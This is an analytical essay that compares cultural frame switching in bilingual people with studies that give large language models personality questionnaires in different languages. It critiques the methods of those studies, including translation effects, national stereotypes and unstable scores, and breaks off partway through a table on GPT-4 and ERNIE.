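If bilingual people score differently on the Spanish and English versions of a questionnaire, the cause may be the translation, or, as some psychologists think, the people themselves may change. *Cultural frame switching* is a shift in outlook or self-description that a cue such as language can trigger in someone who has absorbed two cultures. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing* (2025), a systematic review, describes people adjusting their self-concept, emotions and behaviour to the cultural setting, using ideas and values learned from each culture.

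Researchers have tested bilingual people in both their languages since at least 1964. *Bilingüismo Tardío y Personalidad en Adultos Argentinos y Estadounidenses* (Heidenreich and Lemos, 2025) describes a study from that year in which Ervin asked French–English bilinguals to make up stories about ambiguous pictures. The women's English stories were more often about achievement, and their French ones had more verbal aggression towards peers. *Bilingualism = Multiple Personality Disorder?* (Mixing Memory, 2006) quotes a later example from Hong Kong, in which bilingual managers who answered a values questionnaire in English gave answers closer to those of American managers than those who answered in Chinese.

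In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a personality questionnaire in several languages, citing as their inspiration the idea that people's personalities shift with language. If people's personalities do shift, a model whose scores shift might be reproducing something real about the speakers. How plausible this is depends on how large the human shift is and what causes it.

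### Spanish and English

Most later work starts from *Do bilinguals have two personalities?* (Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues, 2006). The paper first compares 168,451 English speakers in the United States with 1,031 Spanish speakers in Mexico on the Big Five Inventory, a short questionnaire. The Americans scored slightly higher on extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the Mexicans slightly higher on neuroticism.

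The researchers then tested three samples of bilinguals in the two countries. Mixing Memory gives the total as 249 people, and Scientific American gives it as 225. In one of these studies, each person did an interview and the questionnaire in Spanish in one session and in English in another. Across the three samples, bilinguals were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English, which matches the differences between Americans and Mexicans. Mixing Memory reports no significant change in neuroticism or openness, but Amidei and colleagues report that neuroticism was significantly lower in English.

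The effects were small, and scores in the two languages correlated at .8, so people's rankings stayed largely the same. Even with that correlation, a small average shift is a poor guide to how any one person's score changes. If scores have the same standard deviation in both languages, the standard deviation of individual changes is √(2 × (1 − .8)), or about .63, times as large. Suppose the average is .2 standard deviations higher in English, which is conventionally a small effect in psychology. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 38% of people will still score lower in English than in Spanish.

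Translation is hard to rule out as an explanation for the score differences. MPI TalkLing's *Do bilinguals switch between personalities when they switch languages?* gives the example of "I feel little concern for others", which may mean something slightly different in another language. The Psychologist reports that careful analysis excluded this explanation for the 2006 results. Mixing Memory adds that a faulty translation would be unlikely to shift the scores in the predicted directions. But the predictions came from the same two versions of the questionnaire. If the Spanish wording makes people less willing to call themselves sociable, it will lower both Mexicans' scores relative to Americans' and bilinguals' scores in Spanish.

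Two recent studies also tested Spanish–English bilinguals. *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality* (2024) used the Big Five Inventory with 133 Hispanic adults. Heidenreich and Lemos gave the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, the test used to measure the national averages, to 72 Argentines and 59 Americans who had learned their second language after about the age of ten. The table shows scores in English relative to Spanish.

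| Trait | Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues | *Language Dominance and Cultural Identity* | Heidenreich and Lemos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | no clear change | higher | higher |
| Extraversion | higher | higher in each person's dominant language | higher |
| Openness | no clear change | no change reported | lower |
| Agreeableness | higher | higher | no clear change |
| Conscientiousness | higher | higher | no clear change |

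No trait rose or fell consistently in all three. The 2024 study also has a result that fits poorly with cultural frame switching. Participants who identified more strongly with Hispanic culture described themselves as more agreeable in both languages. If Spanish brought out their Hispanic identity, participants should have described themselves as more agreeable in Spanish, but as a group they described themselves as less agreeable.

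Amidei and colleagues report that Dylman and Zakrisson, who tested Swedish–English bilingual students in 2023, also found higher extraversion in English. Swedish was presumably the stronger language for most of the students, so this does not fit the 2024 finding that people are more extraverted in their dominant language. One possible explanation is that Swedes think of English speakers as outgoing. Another is that they use English mainly in sociable settings. *Hej, hello, hola*, an article in The Local about multilingual life in Sweden, describes English as the language of films, television and international friends.

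### Fewer shifts on the longer questionnaires

The longer NEO inventories have mostly shown little change. A 1998 study by McCrae, Yik and colleagues tested 162 bilingual students in Hong Kong and found consistent differences on only three of the 30 facets: excitement seeking, straightforwardness and altruism. McCrae and colleagues also cite studies of bilinguals in Korean, Spanish and Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, in which average scores on most scales were similar to those in English. They present these results as evidence that the translations work. Researchers use the same design to look for cultural frame switching, so a shift in scores could indicate either frame switching or a problem with the questionnaire.

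The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because small changes in all six facets of a trait can add up to a noticeable change in the trait even if no single facet changes clearly. Still, if language brought out a substantially different personality, more than three of the 30 facets should have changed clearly.

Heidenreich and Lemos's study is the exception among the NEO studies. Participants completed the two language versions two weeks apart, in random order. Neuroticism averaged 141.1 in English and 133.0 in Spanish, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Extraversion rose from 142.8 to 150.7, and openness fell by 2.4 points.

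The facet scores are hard to reconcile with those totals. The only facet of neuroticism that changed significantly was self-criticism, which rose by 0.8 points. The other five would have to account for the remaining 7.3 points, about 1.5 each, but none changed significantly. Extraversion has the same problem. Warmth rose by 1.4 points and activity fell by 0.7, so the other four facets would have to account for more than 7 points, though none of them changed significantly. The wording may also account for part of the shift, because the Spanish version was an Argentine adaptation with fairly low internal consistency for extraversion (.67) and openness (.66).

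Other recent tests found little difference between languages. Hancheva (2025), in *Language Matters*, gave 236 Bulgarian–English bilinguals four clinical questionnaires in both languages. These cover problems such as detachment and antagonism rather than the Big Five. Most scores were equivalent, and the largest difference on the five trait scales was .08 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But participants answered both versions in one session, with only a short musical break between them, and may have remembered their answers. In *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* (2024), 39 people in Hong Kong took the Big Five Inventory in Chinese and, about 18 months later, in English. No trait differed significantly. Memory is very unlikely to explain that result, but the sample was too small to rule out a small shift, and the participants were not fully bilingual.

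### Conversations in Hong Kong

Questionnaires show how people describe themselves, which may not be how they behave. Chen and Bond (2010), in *Two languages, two personalities?*, studied both. In their first study, Chinese–English bilinguals in Hong Kong rated themselves, the typical native speaker of Chinese and the typical native speaker of English. In the second, the researchers collected data at three points from written measures and conversations, and varied the language and ethnicity of the person the participants talked to.

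Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* reports that the students came across as more assertive, extraverted and open in English. The ethnicity of the person they were talking to also affected the results. Observers can hear which language someone is speaking, so they may have seen the students as more assertive in English because they think of English as an assertive language. That would not explain an effect of ethnicity, but observers who could see or hear the other person might have been influenced by that person's ethnicity too.

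*The conscientiousness paradox* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern for competence and conscientiousness. Hong Kong bilinguals rated themselves higher on both when they answered in English. In conversation, language and the interviewer's ethnicity changed how participants conveyed their competence, how they rated themselves and how observers rated them. People can sound competent during an interview more easily than they can become more diligent, so these results are clearer evidence of a change in self-presentation than of a change in conscientiousness.

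### Behaviour, standards or performance

Such a shift has at least three possible explanations. People may behave differently in each language, judge the same behaviour by a different standard, or act out their idea of what speakers of the language are like. The observers' ratings in Hong Kong are the best evidence for a change in behaviour. Most of the other studies used only self-reports, which leave all three possibilities open.

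Some evidence supports a change of standard. McCrae, Yik and colleagues compared how Canadian-born Chinese and recent immigrants from Hong Kong rated Chinese undergraduates. They concluded that differences in sense of competence and vulnerability to stress probably came from different cultural standards for judging those traits, but that exposure to Canadian culture seemed to have made people more open and cheerful.

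Agreeableness may be another case, since bilinguals in the 2006 study rated themselves less agreeable in Spanish. *Hablo Inglés y Español* (Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, 2017) describes this result as puzzling because Mexican culture values *simpatía*, a polite, kind manner that avoids conflict. In *Paradox lost*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and Pennebaker (2008) gave Mexican American bilinguals questionnaires and a social task in both languages. They attribute the low self-ratings to modesty, which is part of *simpatía* and discourages people from boasting of their kindness.

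The reference-group effect is a less likely explanation for the 2006 results. If Americans really are more extraverted than Mexicans, a bilingual woman who compares herself with Americans when she answers in English and with Mexicans when she answers in Spanish should seem less extraverted in English, because she is comparing herself with more extraverted people. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found the opposite. Modesty or a quirk of translation would fit their results better, since either would lower both Mexicans' scores and bilinguals' scores in Spanish.

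Chen and Bond favour an explanation closer to performance, in which using a second language brings to mind the perceived norms of the group most associated with it, especially its "prototypic trait profiles", and people then behave accordingly. Such a profile is close to what psychologists measure as a national stereotype. If Chen and Bond are right, stereotypes partly cause bilingual people's shift in personality, and a model that shifted in the same way could be following those stereotypes rather than the speakers' measured traits.

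The results only partly fit the idea that bilinguals imitate the speakers they have in mind. Amidei and colleagues report that Chen and Bond's participants rated English speakers higher on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and Chinese speakers higher on neuroticism and conscientiousness. (They say the participants answered as if they were native speakers, whereas Chen and Bond say the participants rated typical ones.) Observers did find the students more extraverted and open in English. But bilinguals in the 2014 study rated themselves as more conscientious in English, and imitation would predict the opposite.

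Agreeableness among Spanish–English bilinguals does not fit national stereotypes well either. Americans consider the typical American rather disagreeable, and Mexicans have a reputation for kindness, so a bilingual who acted out these stereotypes would be more agreeable in Spanish. Language Log's *Language and personality* also discusses shifts that contradict popular stereotypes. But the bilinguals' own beliefs are what matter, so asking them directly, as Chen and Bond did, is the better test. Not every such belief is a stereotype. A student who speaks up more in English may have learned from experience that English-speaking teachers expect it.

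### Where the comparison with a model fails

A bilingual person has learned each language from particular people in particular places. The Local gives the example of someone who grew up in Sweden in an Indonesian family and associates Indonesian with comfort and a grandmother, and Swedish with work and study. That person may be warmer in Indonesian regardless of what Indonesians in general are like. A model learns each language from text by many people, and its developers then train it further.

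Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues asked 193 Mexican Americans to describe their personalities for 15 minutes in each language, about a week apart. One student wrote in English about her love of learning and her wish for good grades. In Spanish, she described herself as a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. Both descriptions can be true because they cover different parts of her life. A model might well produce a similar pair, but it has no life that anyone could check them against.

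Knowing two languages may not be enough to make a person's personality shift between them. Language Log discusses a 2008 study by Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio in which only bilinguals who had absorbed both cultures switched frames when they changed language. Someone who learned English mainly from lessons and films is a closer match for a model than someone who has lived in two countries, and this study suggests they are also less likely to shift.

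The three explanations also don't apply equally well to models. A model could act out a stereotype much as a person might. It could also learn to answer questions about itself modestly in Spanish. It would then score lower on agreeableness in Spanish, though its replies to users might be as kind as in English, or kinder.

A shift of half a standard deviation in a model also isn't comparable to a shift of that size in people. When psychologists test 249 bilinguals, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. Amidei and colleagues ran GPT-4o 100 times in each condition, so their standard deviation measures only how much one model's answers vary between runs. Bilinguals' scores in their two languages have a correlation of .8, but researchers can't calculate an equivalent figure from a single model. They would have to test many models and see whether those that scored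 as most extraverted in English also did so in Spanish.

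## Personality tests given to models in different languages

Amidei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire in six languages and concluded that its personality changes with the language, as a bilingual person's may. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, one of the researchers, also said in a press release from their university (UOC, *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*) that when GPT-4o played English speakers from five countries, its personalities matched each country's stereotype. The scores are too weak to establish either conclusion, and later tests have many of the same problems.

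### GPT-4o in six languages

The questionnaire was a short form of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, with six yes-or-no questions for each of four scales, scored from 0 to 6. Extraversion and neuroticism mean roughly what they mean in the Big Five. Psychoticism covers impulsiveness and disregard for rules, and the lie scale identifies people who deny ordinary faults to look good. No scale corresponds directly to agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness, so the four scores can't be compared with the full stereotypes from the National Character Survey.

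GPT-4o completed the questionnaire 100 times in each language, using versions that psychologists had adapted and tested. Amidei and colleagues then had Google Translate make new versions from the English one and ran the test again. These are the average scores for extraversion and neuroticism:

| Language | Extraversion, published version | Extraversion, machine translation | Neuroticism, published version | Neuroticism, machine translation |
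|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | – | 3.11 | – |
| Hebrew | 3.12 | 3.35 | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 4.18 | 4.17 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Slovak | 4.45 | 4.15 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Spanish | 3.61 | 4.60 | 2.79 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.81 | 3.74 | 1.19 | 1.75 |

With the published versions, GPT-4o was most extraverted in Slovak and least in English, and its neuroticism was far lower in Turkish than in any other language. Psychoticism produced the most significant differences between languages, but it was also the least internally consistent scale, meaning that its questions agreed least with one another. Its consistency ranged from −.26 to .50, while researchers usually want at least .70. The scale has low consistency in people too.

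GPT-4o's extraversion scores varied widely between runs. In English, they averaged 3.05 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 2.26. Answering the six questions at random would give a standard deviation of about 1.2, and scores spread evenly from 0 to 6 would give 2. GPT-4o must therefore have scored as strongly extraverted in many English runs and strongly introverted in many others, with few runs near the average. The higher Slovak average may mean only that strongly extraverted runs were more common.

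All the instructions were in English, even when the questions were in Hebrew or Turkish, because GPT-4o kept to the required answers more reliably that way. The prompt also told the model, in English, that it was ChatGPT. In an ordinary Turkish conversation, the user's messages would all be in Turkish, so the experiment may have understated the effect of language.

Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found that the Spanish-English bilinguals they tested were more extraverted in English. GPT-4o instead scored higher on extraversion in Spanish (3.61) than in English (3.05). That gap is small enough to be chance, but it grew to about a point and a half with the machine-translated Spanish version.

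### The effect of a second translation

Amidei and colleagues used the machine translations to check whether the differences between languages came from how the published versions phrased the questions. If so, new phrasing should change the scores. They judged the changes to be slight, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, and concluded that the differences probably came from the language itself.

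The neuroticism scores do not support this. The new wording cut the Spanish score from 2.79 to 1.15 and the Hebrew score from 2.70 to 1.29. With the published versions, only one of the fifteen pairs among the six languages, English and Turkish, differed by more than the 1.64-point drop in Spanish. Spanish went from the second-highest neuroticism score to the lowest, and from the fourth-highest extraversion score to the highest. Across all four scales, 10 of the 20 scores from the retranslated versions differed significantly from the originals.

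A real language effect should also leave the languages in roughly the same order after rewording. The order held to some extent for extraversion, where the old and new averages for the five retranslated languages correlate at .50. For neuroticism the correlation is −.09, which gives no sign of a stable order. Five languages are too few for either figure to be precise.

The results in Brazilian Portuguese and Slovak fit the researchers' interpretation better, since GPT-4o scored high on extraversion in both languages whichever version it answered. Google Translate may have introduced errors absent from the published versions, in which case the test was too harsh. A fairer test would use several careful translations into each language and check whether scores differ more between languages than between translations into the same language.

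### Playing people from five countries

In the last experiment, the questionnaire stayed in English and the prompt told GPT-4o to impersonate a native English speaker from a particular country. The first row of this table repeats the scores from the English test without a role.

| Role | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Psychoticism | Lie scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 3.11 | 0.97 | 4.80 |
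| United Kingdom | 4.75 | 3.70 | 0.70 | 4.67 |
| United States | 5.78 | 3.47 | 1.26 | 4.35 |
| Canada | 5.80 | 2.04 | 0.95 | 5.22 |
| Ireland | 5.94 | 3.27 | 1.83 | 4.38 |
| Australia | 5.97 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 4.87 |

Every role raised extraversion by more than the largest gap between languages. But the role prompts changed two things at once, because they had GPT-4o answer as a human instead of as ChatGPT and also gave that human a nationality. The increase therefore doesn't show that nationality matters more than language. Perhaps GPT-4o plays any human as sociable. Testing this would have required a condition in which it played a person from no particular country.

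Four of the five national roles scored within a quarter of a point of the maximum for extraversion, so the questionnaire could hardly show any difference between them. Only the British role scored well below the maximum.

The evidence for stereotypes comes from the model's own explanations. After answering, GPT-4o had to summarize its reasoning with reference to the country's culture. Its summaries did contain stereotypes, describing Australians as laid-back and fun-loving and mentioning British politeness and "craic", the Irish word for lively fun. But the prompt had asked for cultural commentary, and an explanation written after the answers may not describe how the model arrived at them. Amidei and colleagues did not compare the scores with any measured stereotypes, so Kaltenbrunner's statement that the scores matched stereotypes goes beyond what the study tested.

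The prompt also told GPT-4o to respond as a typical native of the country might. This is close to the task people are given in the National Character Survey, so a model that follows the instruction well will produce a stereotype, or at least a belief about the average person. The results show what GPT-4o can produce on request, but an assistant answering an ordinary question in English has no such instruction.

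Canada and the United States are a good test case because their measured personality profiles are similar but their stereotypes contrast. GPT-4o's Canadian and American personas were equally extraverted. The Canadian scored 1.43 points lower on neuroticism and 0.87 points higher on the lie scale, which looks like the stereotype of the calm, well-behaved Canadian. However, Amidei and colleagues also cite 1995 survey data, collected with Eysenck's questionnaires, in which real Canadians scored lower on neuroticism than Americans. The direction of the neuroticism gap is therefore consistent with both the stereotype and the survey.

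The size of the gap could help decide between these explanations, but the study compares only the direction of the human and simulated differences. The extraversion results don't settle the question either. In the 1995 data, Americans were more extraverted than the British, and Canadians were about level with the British. GPT-4o, however, scored as high on extraversion when playing a Canadian as when playing an American. This is evidence against it having accurate knowledge of Canadians, but both roles scored so close to the maximum that a real difference might not have shown.

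### GPT-4 as an American and as a Korean

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, avoided one of these problems by having the model play a human in every condition. In August 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 complete the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, a Big Five questionnaire with only two items per trait. The prompt told the model to play an adult from either the United States or South Korea, and was written entirely in either English or Korean. They ran each combination of model, country and language 1,000 times, which produced 8,000 sets of answers. GPT-3.5 answered too inconsistently to be useful, so the main analysis covers GPT-4.

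In earlier surveys of people, Koreans who answered in Korean scored lower than Americans who answered in English on all five personality traits, including emotional stability, which is neuroticism reversed. GPT-4 also scored lower on all five when it answered in Korean as a Korean than when it answered in English as an American. Niszczota and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can reproduce the differences between the two populations.

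With the other two conditions, an American tested in Korean and a Korean tested in English, GPT-4's gap can be split into the effect of the nationality label and the effect of the language. Scores run from 2 to 14, and a minus sign means a lower score on the Korean side. The last two columns give the effect of changing the label, averaged over both languages, and the effect of changing the language, averaged over both labels. These two effects add up to GPT-4's gap.

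| Trait | Gap between people | GPT-4's gap | Part due to the label | Part due to the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.41 | −0.44 | −1.10 | +0.66 |
| Agreeableness | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.08 | −0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.38 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −0.86 |
| Emotional stability | −1.30 | −0.54 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Openness | −2.30 | −0.72 | −0.48 | −0.24 |

The gap in conscientiousness came almost entirely from the language. GPT-4 scored lower when it played an American in Korean (11.71) than when it played a Korean in English (12.43). For extraversion, playing a Korean lowered the score, while answering in Korean raised it. These effects partly cancelled out, leaving a gap of −0.44, which is smaller than either effect and very close to the human figure.

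Changing the language here also changes the wording of the questionnaire, and the Korean participants answered the same Korean wording as GPT-4. If a Korean item is harder to agree with than its English original, it will lower both the participants' scores and the model's. GPT-4 would then match the gap between the human groups without any knowledge of Koreans, accurate or stereotyped. GPT-4 may also have learned from Korean text to avoid the ends of a rating scale, a habit that Mõttus and colleagues found among South Korean students. That would pull high scores towards the middle, which fits four of the traits but not extraversion, which moved further from the midpoint in Korean.

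GPT-4's scores were also higher and less varied than human scores. On average, they were 1.11 points higher for Americans and 1.70 points higher for Koreans. Niszczota and colleagues suggest that later training on human ratings may have inflated the scores, since high scores on these traits are socially desirable. The standard deviations for simulated Americans were between 0.74 and 1.05, compared with 2.14 to 2.90 for real Americans, even though temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was at its maximum.

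The narrow spread distorts comparisons in standard deviations, the unit psychologists usually use for such gaps. In conscientiousness, GPT-4's two nationalities differed by 1.00 point and the real populations by 1.38. In standard deviations, GPT-4's gap was 1.10 and the human gap .56. A reader who saw only the standardized figures would think GPT-4 had exaggerated the difference, when it had understated it.

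### Knowledge or stereotype

Niszczota and colleagues think GPT-4 most likely learned real differences between Americans and Koreans from its training text. They also consider whether it drew on stereotypes, but point out that national stereotypes are usually inaccurate and so would not have helped it reproduce real patterns.

This argument would be stronger with more countries, because a stereotype with no connection to the truth still gets the direction of a difference right about half the time. Getting all five directions right by chance would have odds of 1 in 32 if the results were independent, but they aren't. Koreans scored lower on five traits that are all considered desirable, so a single tendency to give Koreans less flattering scores would produce all five results. The study has no data on how people stereotype Americans or Koreans, so there is no way to check whether a stereotype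 would have given the same answer.

It is also unclear how large the real difference in openness between Americans and Koreans is. The ten-item questionnaire puts it at .99 standard deviations, but a comparison using a 120-item questionnaire, listed in Niszczota and colleagues' supplement, puts it at .08. If the longer questionnaire is closer to the truth, GPT-4 reproduced a difference that hardly exists. It could have done so because its training text included published results of such surveys, in which case its answers would reflect knowledge of psychology papers rather than of Koreans.

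To tell whether a model relies on knowledge or stereotypes, researchers need cases where the two differ, such as extraversion in Estonia. Niszczota and colleagues also propose testing whether the model simulates differences between the sexes more accurately than differences between countries. A model that relies on stereotypes should do so, because stereotypes about the sexes are more accurate than national ones.

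### Ranking statements instead of rating them

Models tend to give flattering answers on rating scales, and a method from personnel selection makes that harder. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, arranged 120 statements about personality in blocks of three. The statements in a block concerned different traits, but models had rated them about equally desirable. The model being tested then ranked the three from most to least like itself. If a statement indicates a high level of a trait, first place adds a point to that trait's score and last place subtracts one. A model can't rank every desirable statement first, because moving one up moves another down.

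Li and colleagues gave this test to four models in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. The profile of GPT-3.5, the oldest model, changed most between languages, and GPT-4o's changed least. For the other three models, the researchers report lower extraversion in Spanish than in the other languages and lower neuroticism in Chinese. They also report lower openness in French for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical profiles in Chinese. Since different companies developed these two models, Li and colleagues suggest that both may have learned cultural characteristics from Chinese text.

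The models could also have responded in the same way to the same translation. The translated statements came from an open-source website and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, had not undergone rigorous academic validation. The scores are also relative. If a model ranks statements about anxiety lower in Chinese, it has to rank other statements higher, so a drop in neuroticism may reflect a rise in another trait.

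The Spanish result agrees with the human studies but not with GPT-4o's answers to the Eysenck questionnaire. The two studies used different GPT-4o releases (May and November 2024), questions, formats and temperatures, any of which might explain the disagreement. A language effect found with one questionnaire can't be assumed to hold for the model in general.

### Nine models in Chinese and English

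The finding of lower neuroticism in Chinese has also been contradicted. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the models scored lower on emotional stability, which means higher neuroticism, and lower on agreeableness and openness, but higher on extraversion. On a questionnaire about moral values, they gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity in Chinese and less to fairness. These are overall directions, and the size of the shift varied. GPT-5.4's profile changed least, while those of Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemini 2.5 models changed more.

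The models' shifts in agreeableness, openness and neuroticism match what the Hong Kong students in Chen and Bond's study believed about native speakers of the two languages, but the shift in extraversion contradicts what they believed. The match is weak, and Shao and colleagues did not test the shifts against measured national averages. Their human comparison group pooled 603,322 people who had taken one of the questionnaires online, without separating them by country.

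Shao and colleagues also let the models answer "N/A" if a statement had no meaningful equivalent for an AI. They gave the models up to five attempts at each item and accepted any valid answer, but 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% of those in Chinese still had none. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Questions about extraversion and emotional stability were among those the models most often left unanswered.

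These gaps complicate the comparison between languages because the researchers calculated each trait score from whatever items the model had answered. If a model skips a statement about being the life of the party in English but answers it in Chinese, its two extraversion scores come from different sets of questions, and the difference between them may reflect the missing item rather than any change in its other answers. The difference in answering is also informative in itself, since several models were more willing in Chinese than in English to describe themselves in human terms. A user might notice this more readily than a small change in agreeableness.

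### Dialogues in English and Japanese

Questionnaires ask a model about itself, but users mostly ask about other things. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, instead studied what a model writes in conversation, as Won and Hu did with personal advice. GPT-5.2 held ten-turn dialogues with another AI agent, either as a chat partner or as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. Some prompts also gave it a personality trait or told it to speak emotionally or rationally. It held 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations of role, trait and style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's side of each dialogue on the Big Five, from 1 to 5.

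The typical difference between English and Japanese ranged from 0.30 points for agreeableness to 0.50 for neuroticism. When a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated the same English dialogues, its averages typically differed from Gemini's by 0.44 points for openness, 0.53 for conscientiousness and 0.57 for extraversion, which is more than the difference between languages for each of those traits. Neuroticism was the only trait for which the languages clearly differed more than the raters did, by 0.50 points against 0.28.

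Most of the variation came from the instructions in the prompt. Among the English chat dialogues, the instruction to speak emotionally or rationally accounted for about 64% of the variation in rated conscientiousness and 45% in agreeableness. Models also came across as less open when playing a salesperson than when playing a chat partner. An assistant may therefore seem to have a different personality in another language only because people give it different tasks in that language.

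The differences between languages were largest in two of the 54 combinations. GPT-5.2 seemed more neurotic in English than in Japanese both when it was told to chat emotionally and when it played an anxious salesperson who spoke rationally. Japanese conventions for talking to customers or a stereotype of Japanese composure might explain the second case. Gemini might also be less sensitive to signs of anxiety in Japanese, particularly as its rating instructions were in English. Nagao and colleagues had no human raters who could have settled this.

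### Whether the scores measure anything stable

A personality score is useful only if it stays much the same when irrelevant details change. Shao and colleagues gave nine models the questionnaires five times in each language, and each model's answers within a language were very similar. A program trained on four of the runs could identify which model had produced the fifth with about 82% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was still 73% to 78% accurate. Models therefore have recognizable patterns of answers that partly persist when the language changes.

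Models' answers are less consistent when the wording or order of the questions changes. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 random orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to zero in most tests to minimize randomness. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Having models reason before answering generally made their answers less consistent.

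That figure is for answers to single questions, whereas a trait score averages eight or more answers. If the answers vary independently, averaging nine of them reduces a standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1. But they probably do not vary independently when a model can see its earlier answers, as it could in the tests of question order, because one early answer may influence many later ones. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each question in a separate conversation.

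Sensitivity to paraphrase is a particular problem for research on language, because translation changes the wording at least as much as paraphrasing does. In the four largest models that Tosato and colleagues tested this way, paraphrasing made answers vary significantly more than reordering alone. If researchers use only one English and one Chinese version of each question, they cannot tell how much of a difference comes from the language and how much would have appeared between two English versions. Shao and colleagues tried a second set of instructions in both languages, and some models' scores changed although the meaning was the same. But they collected the two sets of results about two months apart, so updates to the models might also be responsible.

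Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, tested six models and found that their neuroticism and extraversion scores also changed with sampling temperature. Amidei and colleagues set the temperature at 1, Niszczota and colleagues at 2, and Li and colleagues at 0 for their comparison of languages, so the three studies' scores for these two traits are hard to compare.

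Sometimes a model's answers are inconsistent even within one questionnaire. A conscientious person should agree with a statement about being orderly and disagree with one about being messy. Li and colleagues checked this in English by reversing the scores of the negative statements and comparing them with the scores of the positive ones. The two averages typically differed by about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale for GPT-4o, and by 4.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, because it gave similar ratings to opposite statements. Psychologists would treat such answers from a person as careless and probably discard them.

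Questions that make no sense for a machine do not seem to explain the unstable answers on their own. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questions to suit a language model, for example by replacing an item about being depressed with one about focusing on negative aspects, and the answers were just as unstable. The rewritten items were not validated either, so this does not rule out better questions.

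Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They list six criteria that psychologists expect a personality trait to meet: it comes from something internal, lasts over time, holds across situations, distinguishes individuals, helps to predict behaviour and summarises it meaningfully. After reviewing the research, they conclude that models' questionnaire scores do not fully meet any of them. For example, models change their answers with the prompt and the conversation partner, and most of them present much the same agreeable, conscientious and calm profile.

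Results published six months later by Shao and colleagues weaken one part of this criticism. Their nine models shared a flattering profile but still differed from one another on 19 of 20 scales, and a program could tell them apart. This is evidence of individual differences but not of personality, and Shao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In the UOC press release, Amidei similarly cautions that the scores are useful indicators but not exact measures, and that they are not directly comparable with human results.

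A model's scores could show whether it follows national stereotypes even if it has no personality in the human sense, provided they were stable in each language and indicated how it treats users in that language. Zierahn and colleagues describe the evidence on the second condition as mixed. When a prompt assigns a model a personality, the assigned traits often affect its writing and choices. But in several studies, models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict their honesty, social bias or tendency to flatter users. None of the studies that compared questionnaire scores between languages reports whether a model that scores as more agreeable in one language also writes more agreeable replies in it.

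## Experiments that separate language from nationality

Someone in Osaka who asks an assistant for advice in Japanese rarely adds that they are Japanese, so the model has only the language to go on. Amidei and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4o which nationality to play. To separate the two cues, researchers can send the same request in four versions:

| | No nationality label | "I am from Japan" |
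|---|---|---|
| In English | A | B |
| In Japanese | C | D |

The difference between C and A is the effect of the language, and the difference between B and A is the effect of the label. If the reply changes in B but not in C, the model has learned associations with Japanese people but applies them only when someone names the country. If it changes in C, the language alone is enough to change it. Comparing D with B shows whether the language still matters when the country has already been named.

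This design can't identify a stereotype on its own, because a nationality label may prompt accurate knowledge of a country and a language may bring out a caricature of its speakers. Researchers also need good data on what people in the country do or believe, and few of the experiments have it.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, compared English with Chinese in two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They used measures of two ideas from cultural psychology. The first is social orientation, which is independent if people put their own goals first and interdependent if they put the group first. The second is cognitive style. An analytic thinker concentrates on individual objects and formal logic, and a holistic thinker pays more attention to context and relationships. Dolan (2026), in *A simple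 language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the tasks and results:

| Task | Result in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Rate statements about loyalty to a group | More collectivist |
| Choose overlapping circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues | More overlap |
| Explain someone's behaviour by personality or situation | More weight on the situation |
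| Judge arguments that are logically valid but have absurd conclusions | More often rejected the argument |
| Estimate the chance of a change, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults | Higher estimates |

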